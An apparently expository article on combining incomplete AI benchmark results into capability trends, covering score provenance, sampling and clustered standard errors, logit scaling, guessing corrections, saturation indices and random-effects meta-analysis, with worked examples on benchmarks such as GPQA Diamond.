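# Combining AI benchmark results into capability trends, and how uncertain those trends are

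## What benchmark scores are and why they need combining

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. Hundreds exist, developers, universities and testing firms run them under different conditions, and no model has a score on all of them. To estimate how fast AI capability is growing, researchers therefore have to combine incomplete results into one measure, track it over time, and estimate how uncertain the trend is. The methods come mainly from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, and from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who took different tests.

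OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its scores on seven standard benchmarks, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists fourteen benchmarks, including 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test. The two lists have no benchmark in common, so we can't compare the scores directly to tell which model is more capable, or by how much.

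Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-4, although GPT-4 has the higher percentages. Neither list of scores is enough to work out how much more capable it is. That also depends on how much harder Humanity's Last Exam is than MMLU, which can be estimated from AI models that have attempted both, or from a chain of AI models and benchmarks that connects the two.

### What goes into a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a European Commission review of about 110 critical studies, defines a benchmark as test data plus a performance metric that a research community takes to represent some task or ability. This definition leaves out the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and attempt limits used to run an AI model on the benchmark. The harness can greatly affect the score. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics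 problems, when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got 11% with its own harness, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

Scoring rules can also produce odd results. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Epoch AI ran the AI model Yi-34B-Chat on it sixteen times and got an average of 15%, because Epoch AI's scoring rule gives no credit for answers in the wrong format.

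A first-party score comes from the AI model's developer, and a third-party score comes from anyone else. The two can differ. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not find the exact cause, since testers often do not publish their prompts.

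Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best AI model from each of eight developers. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. This comparison gives no evidence that developers routinely inflate their scores, but it covers only one benchmark and one AI model per developer, and with standard errors of 2 to 3 points it could easily miss a small bias.

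Third-party testers also depend on developers. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a leaderboard, tested Claude Fable 5 using pre-release access from Anthropic. Some requests to the model trigger safeguards and go to a weaker model instead, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that could not fully evaluate it for this reason. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the next version scores 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, if tasks that weaker models helped with can count as successes, and 79.03% if they all count as failures.

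### Where the scores come from

Developers publish scores in the model cards and technical reports that accompany a release. Benchmark creators and testing firms keep leaderboards. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub collects scores from both sources and adds results from Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent settings across AI models. Epoch AI uses the hub's data to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale.

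In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) needed such a scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality, and tallied where 4,605 scores came from. Epoch AI's own runs supplied 23.3%, third-party leaderboards 33.9% and developers 26.0%. The remaining 16.8% had no attributable source.

Older benchmarks tend to rely more on scores reported by developers. Of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, 14 rely on developers' reports, and these are mostly older tests such as MMLU, GSM-8K and HellaSwag, which also appear in GPT-4's launch table. Similarly, Zhu found that developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones, against 19% on the rest. So the early part of a long trend, and the links between its older and newer models, depend more on developers' own scores than the recent part does.

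### Why one benchmark cannot carry a long trend

A single benchmark, however good, can't track AI progress indefinitely, because it separates models only while their scores lie between its floor and ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each end. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3, released years later, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

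*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest achievable in practice. If the top models tie well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. The distinction matters for trends because a tie at 60% could be evidence that progress has slowed, but a tie at 95% can't show how fast models are improving.

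Benchmarks saturate quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a looser threshold for saturation, a score of at least 80% by any AI model, and finds that 27 of 52 benchmarks had reached it, including nearly all of those released before 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, a table in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's three strongest AI models of mid-2026 at 93.9%, 95.0% and 95.5%, but has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

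Benchmark designers respond by making new tests very hard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best current AI models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. This leaves room for scores to rise, but the test can't be used to measure earlier progress, because every earlier AI model scores about zero on it.

The room for higher scores may not last long either. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. By the middle of the year, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of that rise could come from corrections to the questions, since Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of Tier 4 at 40%. But if Opus 4.5 took that version, its score on the sound problems alone would still be below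 17%.

A single benchmark could range from trivial questions to nearly impossible ones, but it would need a great many questions to be precise. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure capability precisely over a narrow range. If the same thousand are spread over a wide range, only a few fall near any one AI model's level, so the measurement is noisy. Someone would also have to write the hard questions before any AI model could answer them.

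### A table with most cells empty

Researchers therefore work with many short-lived benchmarks, which produce results like those in the table below. GPT-4's MMLU score comes from OpenAI, and its GPQA score comes from *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper presenting a rival AI model. The other GPQA scores come from Epoch AI and its benchmarking hub, with the developer's figure first and Epoch AI's second. The remaining scores come from R&D World, The Decoder and Anthropic. Blank cells mean that none of these sources gives a score, though others may have run some of the missing tests.

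| AI model | MMLU | GPQA | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | 35.7% | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 65% / 55% | | | | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | | 85.7% / 84.5% | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | | | 58.6% | about 75% | 52.2% | |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | | | 80.0% | 88% | | |
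| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | | | | | 74.2% | 69.9% |

GPQA connects the top three rows, and three other benchmarks connect the bottom three. No benchmark connects the two groups, so nobody could work out from these scores how far GPT-4 lies below Claude Fable 5.2. One more score, such as GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, would connect them, but all the error in that score would pass into the answer.

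Even scores listed under the same benchmark name do not always come from the same test. *ChatGLM* does not specify whether its GPQA score is for the Diamond questions. According to a footnote in Anthropic's launch table, different developers' scores on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench come from different tasks.

Larger collections have many more links, though most of their cells are empty too. After dropping every AI model with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the cells. Zhu kept the models with few scores, and that panel of 782 AI models and 64 benchmarks has about 8% of its cells filled. Only 357 of its 3,796 filled cells contain more than one published score, so the great majority have no second score to compare with the first.

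Some gaps will probably stay open. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired AI models, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026, and currently plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026. After a shutdown, the AI model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access for longer. AI models from the middle of the period could connect old benchmarks to new ones, but there is little time left to run them on more tests.

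### Meta-analysis, and how far the likeness goes

Medicine has a well-developed method for combining results from separate studies, called meta-analysis. Each study contributes an estimate and a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. The pooled estimate is an average of the studies' estimates, each weighted by one divided by its squared standard error, so more precise studies count for more. Suppose one trial of a drug finds a fall in blood pressure of 6 points with a standard error of 1, and another finds a fall of 10 with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 1/4, so the pooled estimate is (6 + 2.5) / 1.25 = 6.8, with a standard error of 0.9.

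That calculation assumes that both trials measured the same true effect, but they may not have. For example, the second trial may have enrolled sicker patients, whom the drug helps more. Statisticians call real variation in the effect heterogeneity and write its variance as τ², which they add to each study's squared standard error before computing the weights. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2, then τ² is 4, the weights become 1/5 and 1/8, and the pooled estimate moves to 7.5 with a standard error of 1.75. The second trial now has more influence on the estimate, and the standard error has nearly doubled.

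In the AI case, the equivalent of a trial is one evaluation of one AI model on one benchmark through one harness. The effect is the score, and the publication is a model card, a leaderboard entry or a record in Epoch AI's hub. Heterogeneity is the real variation in scores caused by differences between harnesses. Pooling across benchmarks also requires a common unit, because a point on MMLU is not equivalent to a point on FrontierMath. Two such units are the ECI and the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI model completes half the time.

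The analogy with drug trials is weak in some important ways. Different trials enroll different patients, so their chance errors are independent and tend to cancel, whereas evaluations on GPQA Diamond all use the same questions. If those questions happen to suit a particular AI model, every evaluation will overstate its ability. Worse, two published scores may come from a single measurement. *ChatGLM* lists GPT-4 at 86.4% on MMLU, 92.0% on GSM-8K and 67.0% on the coding test HumanEval. These scores match OpenAI's own figures to the decimal and are very likely copies. A meta-analyst who counted them as independent confirmation would be overconfident.

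AI developers often report their own models' scores, and they choose the benchmarks, the harness and which scores to publish. They can also train a model on benchmark material. OpenAI disclosed that it had put part of GSM-8K's training set into GPT-4's training data. It also left out its results on another benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of the test had accidentally got into the training data. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the evaluations they report. To counter this, it uses its own runs and independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome.

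### What can go wrong between a test run and a forecast

Error enters at each step, in roughly this order.

1. Questions and runs. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and an AI model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.
2. Setup. Harnesses and settings change scores. In the figures that R&D World compiled, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on the web-search test BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.
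3. Selection. Developers choose what to publish, and the people who pool the scores choose again. For the ECI, Epoch AI takes the highest score that an AI model achieved on each benchmark under any setting.
4. Linking of benchmarks. Zhu removed six linking benchmarks with signs of leakage into training data. The ranking of AI models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the distances between them did, and under two of three methods the contribution of capability to the price index fell by about half.
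5. Trend shape. The same points may fit a straight line or a bent one. Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast. By frontier they mean the AI models that set a new record when they were released.
6. Extrapolation. A trend can fit the past well and still change. A line that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, took over the frontier.

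The error bar on a published score usually reflects only variation across questions and runs. Epoch AI's charts, for example, show one standard error either side of the score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, that bar runs from 52% to 58%. Anthropic's score of 65% is more than three standard errors above Epoch AI's average. Anthropic's score also has sampling error, so chance may explain part of the gap. More runs through Epoch AI's harness would narrow its error bar but would not bring the two scores closer.

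## The sampling error of a single score

When a benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, the error bar on an AI model's score usually comes from the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of questions and p is the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen question correctly. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the score is the average. The variance of one result is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Variances of independent results add, so the total over n questions has variance n·p(1−p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that.

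GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 74% to 86%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave the first full account of this reasoning for language models, with corrections for related questions, repeated runs and comparisons between AI models.

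The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies, each with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero.

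Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed at that accuracy. For 198 correct answers out of 198, it runs from 98.1% to 100%.

### Why scores near the ceiling are uninformative

At 95% on the same 198 questions, the standard error is only 1.5 points, so the score looks more precise than one of 80%. But the same proportional reduction in wrong answers also adds fewer points near 100%. Going from 80% to 90% halves an AI model's wrong answers, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, which is a quarter as many points.

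On the logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), these two steps are similar in size, at 0.81 and 0.72 logits. The logit is also the natural unit for capability, because scales such as the ECI use a logistic curve to relate capability to scores, as Epoch AI explains.

A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the standard error of p, √(p(1−p)/n), by that factor gives the standard error of the logit, 1/√(n·p(1−p)). The table applies both formulas to a 198-question benchmark.

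| Score | Expected wrong answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 40 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

As a score approaches 100%, its error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. A score of 95% on 198 questions means about ten wrong answers, and three more or three fewer would change the capability estimate considerably. A benchmark would need about 670 questions to measure an AI model at 95% as precisely, in logits, as 198 questions measure one at 80%. The last row is only rough, because the formula is inaccurate with so few wrong answers. A perfect score sets a lower limit on capability but no upper limit. Precision in logits also falls near 0%.

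In a meta-analysis, the 95% score gets 3.4 times the weight of the 80% score if the weights are computed in points, and logits reverse that ratio. Logit weights are the sensible choice for estimating capability.

### These questions, or all questions like them

An error bar can show the uncertainty in either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the AI model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Only the error bar for generalized accuracy includes error from the choice of questions.

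The variance of a result comes partly from variation between questions, since some are harder than others, and partly from variation between attempts at the same question. Averaging K runs divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between attempts is 1/6. On 198 questions, one run gives a standard error of 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.6 for generalized accuracy. Sixteen runs reduce the error for benchmark accuracy to 0.7 points, but the error for generalized accuracy only to 2.2. With unlimited runs, the error for benchmark accuracy would fall to zero, while the error for generalized accuracy would level off at about 2.1.

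A very small error bar may mean only that the tester ran the same questions many times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals because they are computed from the spread between runs, which leaves out the choice of questions. By contrast, the simple formula makes the interval too wide if the aim is to measure accuracy on the benchmark's exact questions, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency of work by Keller and colleagues. In their tests of 22 AI models, some pairs could differ significantly on the exact GPQA Diamond questions but not on questions of that kind in general.

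Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies. It can also reveal differences between tasks with the same average score. For example, the tested AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On the task about reading tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much worse on some questions than on others. On the task about spotting logical fallacies, more of the variation was between attempts at the same question.

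Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for capability trends, because the aim is to forecast more than how AI models will do on 198 particular science questions. But the "population" of similar questions is hypothetical, and benchmark developers generally choose questions deliberately instead of at random. The formula can't account for error from a biased choice, such as a preference for questions that existing AI models get wrong.

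Variation between attempts is large for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three AI models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

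Lowering an AI model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, doesn't always remove this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because doing so can change the score itself and can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which more runs don't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of 0 makes the AI model always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, fit this pattern. Most of the variation was between questions at temperature 0.2 and between attempts at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

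### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. An AI model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how results within a group vary together:

SE² (clustered) = p(1−p)/n + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group, of (s₁ − s̄)(s₂ − s̄)

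Here s₁ and s₂ are the results on the two questions and s̄ is the average score. If results within a group are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's AI models. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions on 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the score was only as precise as one from about 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

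Grouping sometimes matters less. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks AI models by comparing their research proposals in 200 groups of six related pairs. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the most common ranking did not change. The correction is still worth making, since a reader usually can't tell in advance whether a benchmark is more like DROP or RACE-H.

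### Comparing two AI models

If two AI models take different sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. If both scores have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. Two AI models that both score around 80% on separate sets of 198 questions would therefore need to differ by about 8 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

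If two AI models take the same questions, an evaluator can subtract their results question by question. The variance of the difference is then Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The same questions tend to be hard for different AI models, so the covariance is positive and the error is smaller. Wang derives a rule of thumb from more than a hundred thousand pairs of AI models that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. In the GPQA Diamond case, that lowers the gap needed for significance from 8 points to between 5 and 6.

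Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error further, because much of the error left after pairing is variation between attempts. For the coding test HumanEval, with 164 questions and scores near 50%, Wang estimates that the smallest significant gap is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

Miller's planning example uses a stricter criterion, the gap that an evaluation would detect 80% of the time. On 198 shared questions, that gap is 13.2 points with one run per AI model and 7.5 with ten. Both figures are slightly too high because the paper uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference between questions, while its own inputs give 1/12. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's advice that a new benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point gap. The corrected number is about 730, assuming that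 averaging has removed all variation between attempts.

Leaderboards compare many AI models at once, which increases the chance of a false difference. Four equally good models form six pairs to test, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found in simulation that at least one pair appeared to differ 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The paper also compared six small AI models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly when tested separately, and 3 after correction for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that about a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant.

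Pairing requires the results for each question, which testers often do not publish. Ho and colleagues used average scores in their capability scale partly because results for each question were unavailable for many benchmarks. Anyone who pools published averages has the same problem and has to either use the wider unpaired error or guess the correlation.

Many benchmark papers do not report even the simple error. Of the benchmarks reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), only 16.0% had any statistical testing. That figure covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it does not show how often developers include error bars in their model launch tables. Proposed standards are getting stricter. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for AI in software engineering, requires a confidence interval for every primary result, the exact model version and the date of the run.

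### Guessing and wrong answer keys

On a four-option test, an AI model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Some answer keys are also wrong, so an AI model that knows everything may score below 100%. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), errors in MMLU's answer key are common enough to change how AI models rank. A simple rescaling deals with both limits:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (attainable maximum − guessing rate)

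If the answer key has no errors, a four-option test has a guessing rate of 1/4 and a maximum score of 1, so the formula reduces to (4s − 1)/3, where s is the raw score. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, uses this version to put its question formats on one scale. A raw score of 50% becomes 33% on four-option questions, but 0% on a format where guessing earns 50%.

Suppose that an AI model scores 90% on a four-option test, and that 5% of the answer keys are wrong, so the attainable maximum is 95%. The corrected score is (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 92.9%, compared with 86.7% if the maximum were 100%. The difference is 0.69 logits, nearly three times the standard error of the uncorrected score on 198 questions. The correction also increases the standard error, to 0.25 logits with a maximum of 100% and 0.46 with a maximum of 95%. Near the ceiling, a small mistake about the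 share of wrong keys can therefore change the corrected score by more than its standard error.

The attainable maximum is hard to know without checking every question. The best score so far can serve as an estimate, but it has sampling error, and a better AI model may exceed it. A model that saw the faulty key in training could also score above the true maximum. The guessing rate is uncertain too, because a model that rules out two options will guess correctly half the time, and one that gives its answer in the wrong format may get no credit. Yi-34B-Chat's average of 15% on GPQA Diamond would become −13% after correction for guessing, and a negative score has no logit.

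### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, published in February 2026, measures how far sampling error hides the differences between leading AI models. For each of 60 text benchmarks, it divides the gap between the first- and fifth-highest scores by the standard error of that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It equals 1 when the five scores are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had what the paper calls high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

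These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root when computing the standard error, which they did to keep test size from dominating the index. They list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198, and top scores from 87.7% down to 82.9%. Their method treats the test as having about 24 questions and gives a high index of 0.80. With 198 questions and the ordinary standard error, the index would be 0.16, which is low on the paper's scale. Even then, an ordinary unpaired test would find no significant difference between first and fifth place. So the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

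In a regression that included all the benchmarks' properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone is weak evidence, since 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

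Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only 8 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests saturated at similar rates. Benchmarks written by experts saturated less than crowdsourced ones, but they were also newer, so the study can't separate the effects of authorship and age.

The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, so it can be high even when the leading AI models all do badly. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated and could separate AI models again once a better model appears.

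## Pooling several reports of one AI model on one benchmark

Scores that several testers report for one AI model on one benchmark can differ by more than sampling error, because the testers chose different harnesses and settings. Meta-analysis has two statistical models for pooling such reports, and they can give very different uncertainties for the pooled score.

Both start from the same equation:

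yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score in report i, and μ is the average true score across setups. The term uᵢ is how much the setup in report i raises or lowers the true score, and eᵢ is the sampling error, with standard error sᵢ. The common-effect model assumes that every uᵢ is zero, so the scores differ only through sampling error. The random-effects model treats the uᵢ as draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ², called the heterogeneity, and estimates τ² from the spread of the reported scores.

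### A worked example

Suppose four testers run one AI model on one benchmark, each with a different setup, and get 72%, 78%, 81% and 87%. (These numbers are invented.) Each score has a run-to-run error of 1.5 points. Because the errors are equal, both statistical models weight the reports equally and give a pooled score of 79.5%.

Under the common-effect model, the standard error of the pooled score is 1.5/√4, or 0.75 points, so the 95% interval is 79.5 ± 1.5. The lowest and highest reports lie about six points outside that interval, which suggests that chance alone did not produce the spread. Cochran's Q statistic tests this:

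Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)², where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and μ̂ is the pooled score

The four reports differ from 79.5 by −7.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 7.5 points. The squares of these differences add up to 117, and dividing by 1.5² gives Q = 52. If the setups were equivalent, Q would average 3 (the number of reports minus one) and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value, with k for the number of reports:

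τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

In the example this is 49/1.333 = 36.75, so τ is about 6.1 points. The main alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which picks the τ² that makes the observed spread most probable, while accounting for μ̂ being estimated from the same reports. The two methods agree when all the standard errors are equal, as they are here.

The I² statistic is the share of the variation between reports that is not due to chance:

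I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

I² is 94% in the example. It depends on how precise each report is as well as on how much the setups differ. If every tester had a standard error of 6 points and τ were still 6.1, I² would be about 50%. τ is the better measure of how far apart the setups are, and it is in the same units as the scores.

Under the random-effects model, each report gets a weight of wᵢ* = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The Hartung–Knapp method then computes the standard error of the pooled score from the spread that the reports actually show:

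SE² = Σ wᵢ*(yᵢ − μ̂)² / ((k − 1) Σwᵢ*)

It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, because a few reports give only a rough estimate of the spread. For four reports the multiplier is 3.18. The standard error is 3.1 points, and the 95% interval is 79.5 ± 9.9, more than six times as wide as under the common-effect model.

That interval is for the average over setups. Someone who wants to know what a fifth tester would find needs the prediction interval:

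μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

This gives 79.5 ± 21.7, or 57.8% to 101.2%. The upper end is impossible, so the calculation should use logits, which always convert back to values below 100%. The table shows both versions, and the logit version uses REML to estimate τ².

| What the 95% interval covers | Computed in points | Computed in logits and converted back |
|---|---|---|
| The average, if all setups are equivalent | 78.0% to 81.0% | 76.3% to 79.4% |
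| The average over differing setups | 69.6% to 89.4% | 67.9% to 88.2% |
| The true score in a new setup | 57.8% to 101.2% | 50.3% to 94.0% |

In logits the standard errors are no longer equal. The 72% report becomes the most precise and gets 3.2 times the weight of the 87% report under the common-effect model, which lowers the pooled score to 77.9%. The random-effects estimate barely changes, at 79.9%, because τ² is much larger than any of the sampling variances and makes the weights nearly equal. The two estimates of τ now differ, with REML giving 0.38 logits and DerSimonian–Laird giving 0.35.

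Reports from more testers would narrow the interval for the average score, but beyond a point they would not narrow the prediction interval, which covers the score in a new setup such as an unfamiliar harness. With a hundred setups and the same spread, we would know the average to within 1.2 points but could predict the score in a new setup only to within 12.

Four reports are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Its 95% interval in the example runs from about 3 to 23 points, so the data fit both modest and very large setup effects. With two reports, the method is almost useless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two GPQA Diamond scores, 65% from Anthropic and 55% from Epoch AI, average 60% if weighted equally, and the Hartung–Knapp interval is ± 64 points. When a few reports happen to agree closely, the Hartung–Knapp interval can instead be too narrow, even narrower than the common-effect one, and a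 careful analyst would use the wider of the two.

### Error that all the testers share

The four testers in the example used the same questions, so the error from the choice of questions is about the same in all four scores. That error doesn't affect the spread between reports, so neither Q nor τ² can detect it, and it doesn't average out when more testers join. If v is the standard error from the choice of questions, the variance of the pooled score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

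(τ² + s²)/k + v²

In Miller's example of a 198-question test, v is about 2.1 points. Including it raises the standard error of the pooled score from 3.1 to 3.8 points under the random-effects model, and from 0.75 to 2.2 under the common-effect model. With a hundred testers, the first term would fall to about 0.4 points squared under the random-effects model, but the total standard error would still be about 2.2 points. A more precise estimate of generalized accuracy therefore requires more questions, since twenty more leaderboards running the same test would help little.

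### Meta-analyses of AI scores are rare

Researchers have seldom applied these methods to AI scores. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 fit random-effects models to such scores, though there may be others. None of these papers combines several reports of one AI model's score on one benchmark.

*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) comes closest to a conventional meta-analysis. It covers 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, and its pooled accuracy is 80% (95% interval 75% to 85%). About 71% of the variation lay between studies and 29% between results within the same study, which leaves almost none for sampling error. A common-effect model would therefore have been badly wrong, because it assumes that results differ only through sampling error.

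*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) applies a random-effects model to test sets, treating them as a sample from a larger population of datasets. It estimates τ² by REML and uses the Hartung–Knapp interval. The paper calls a difference between two systems "generalisable to new datasets" only if it is significant under this model. It gives a weaker label to a difference that is significant only on the average of its own test sets.

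*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) pools a behavioral ratio across eight AI models that simulate human users. With one prompt format, the pooled ratio was 0.068, and its 95% interval of 0.037 to 0.099 excluded zero. The prediction interval ran from −0.021 to 0.157, so a new family of AI models could plausibly show no effect. A second format, which used a structured table, had a higher I² than the first (85% versus 63%) but a lower τ (0.028 versus 0.033).

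A related paper, *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), accounts for variation between languages when scores are averaged over many of them, by resampling which languages are included. It warns that underestimating variation makes too many differences between AI models look significant.

### How much the harness matters

Harness effects range from undetectable to very large. METR, a research group that measures the time horizons of AI models, normally uses two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a loop in which the AI model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe gets advice before each step, generates several possible actions and executes the highest-rated one. Critics suspected that METR would get better results with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own AI models.

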